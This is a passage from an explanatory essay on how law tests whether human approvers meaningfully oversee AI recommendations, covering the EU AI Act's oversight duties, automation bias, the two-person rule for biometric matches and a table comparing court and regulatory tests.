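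Evidence of procedure is still useful. An approver who can't open the weather report, or who risks discipline for overruling the system, is unlikely to correct its mistakes. A regulator can check for both problems without knowing what she would have decided alone. Fixing them gives her a chance to decide independently, but it doesn't prove that she did.

### Human oversight under the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, and interpret, disregard or reverse the system's output. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

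The Digital Omnibus has postponed these duties along with the logging duties, to December 2027 or August 2028 depending on the type of system.

Of these requirements, awareness of automation bias is the most relevant to influence, but people can know about a bias and still be affected by it. The physicians in the trial by Qazi and colleagues had all taken a course on evaluating AI output, and wrong recommendations still lowered their scores. Article 14 doesn't limit the share of wrong recommendations that approvers may accept, so a provider could meet its design duties with a clear screen, good instructions and a working override button.

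The article has a stricter rule for systems that identify people from a distance, for example by recognising their faces. At least two people must separately verify and confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with an exception for some policing, migration and border uses. A second person may catch an error the first missed. But both start from the match the system proposed, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two people who each picked the face from a set without knowing the system's choice.

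The main tests differ in what they examine:

| Test | What it examines | Evidence of the AI's influence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Loomis* | Whether other factors support the sentence | The judge's reasons and later statement |
| T-323 | Whether the judge reasoned before consulting ChatGPT | The order of the judgment and his testimony |
| High Court in *Gummadi Usha Rani* | Whether the order applied the law correctly | None needed |
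| *Pooja Ramesh Singh* | Whether invented precedents entered the decision | None needed |
| Harmless-error review | Whether an error affected the result | An inference from the record |
| SCHUFA | Whether lenders draw strongly on a score | The usual outcome after a low score |
| Data protection criteria | Authority, competence and genuine assessment | Indirect, such as routine agreement |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Whether people are able to oversee the system | None needed |

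None of these tests requires an office to withhold advice at random or plant errors, but an office that has done so could offer the results as evidence. If its approvers accept nearly every planted error, a regulator would have good reason to doubt that their involvement is meaningful, however much authority they have on paper.
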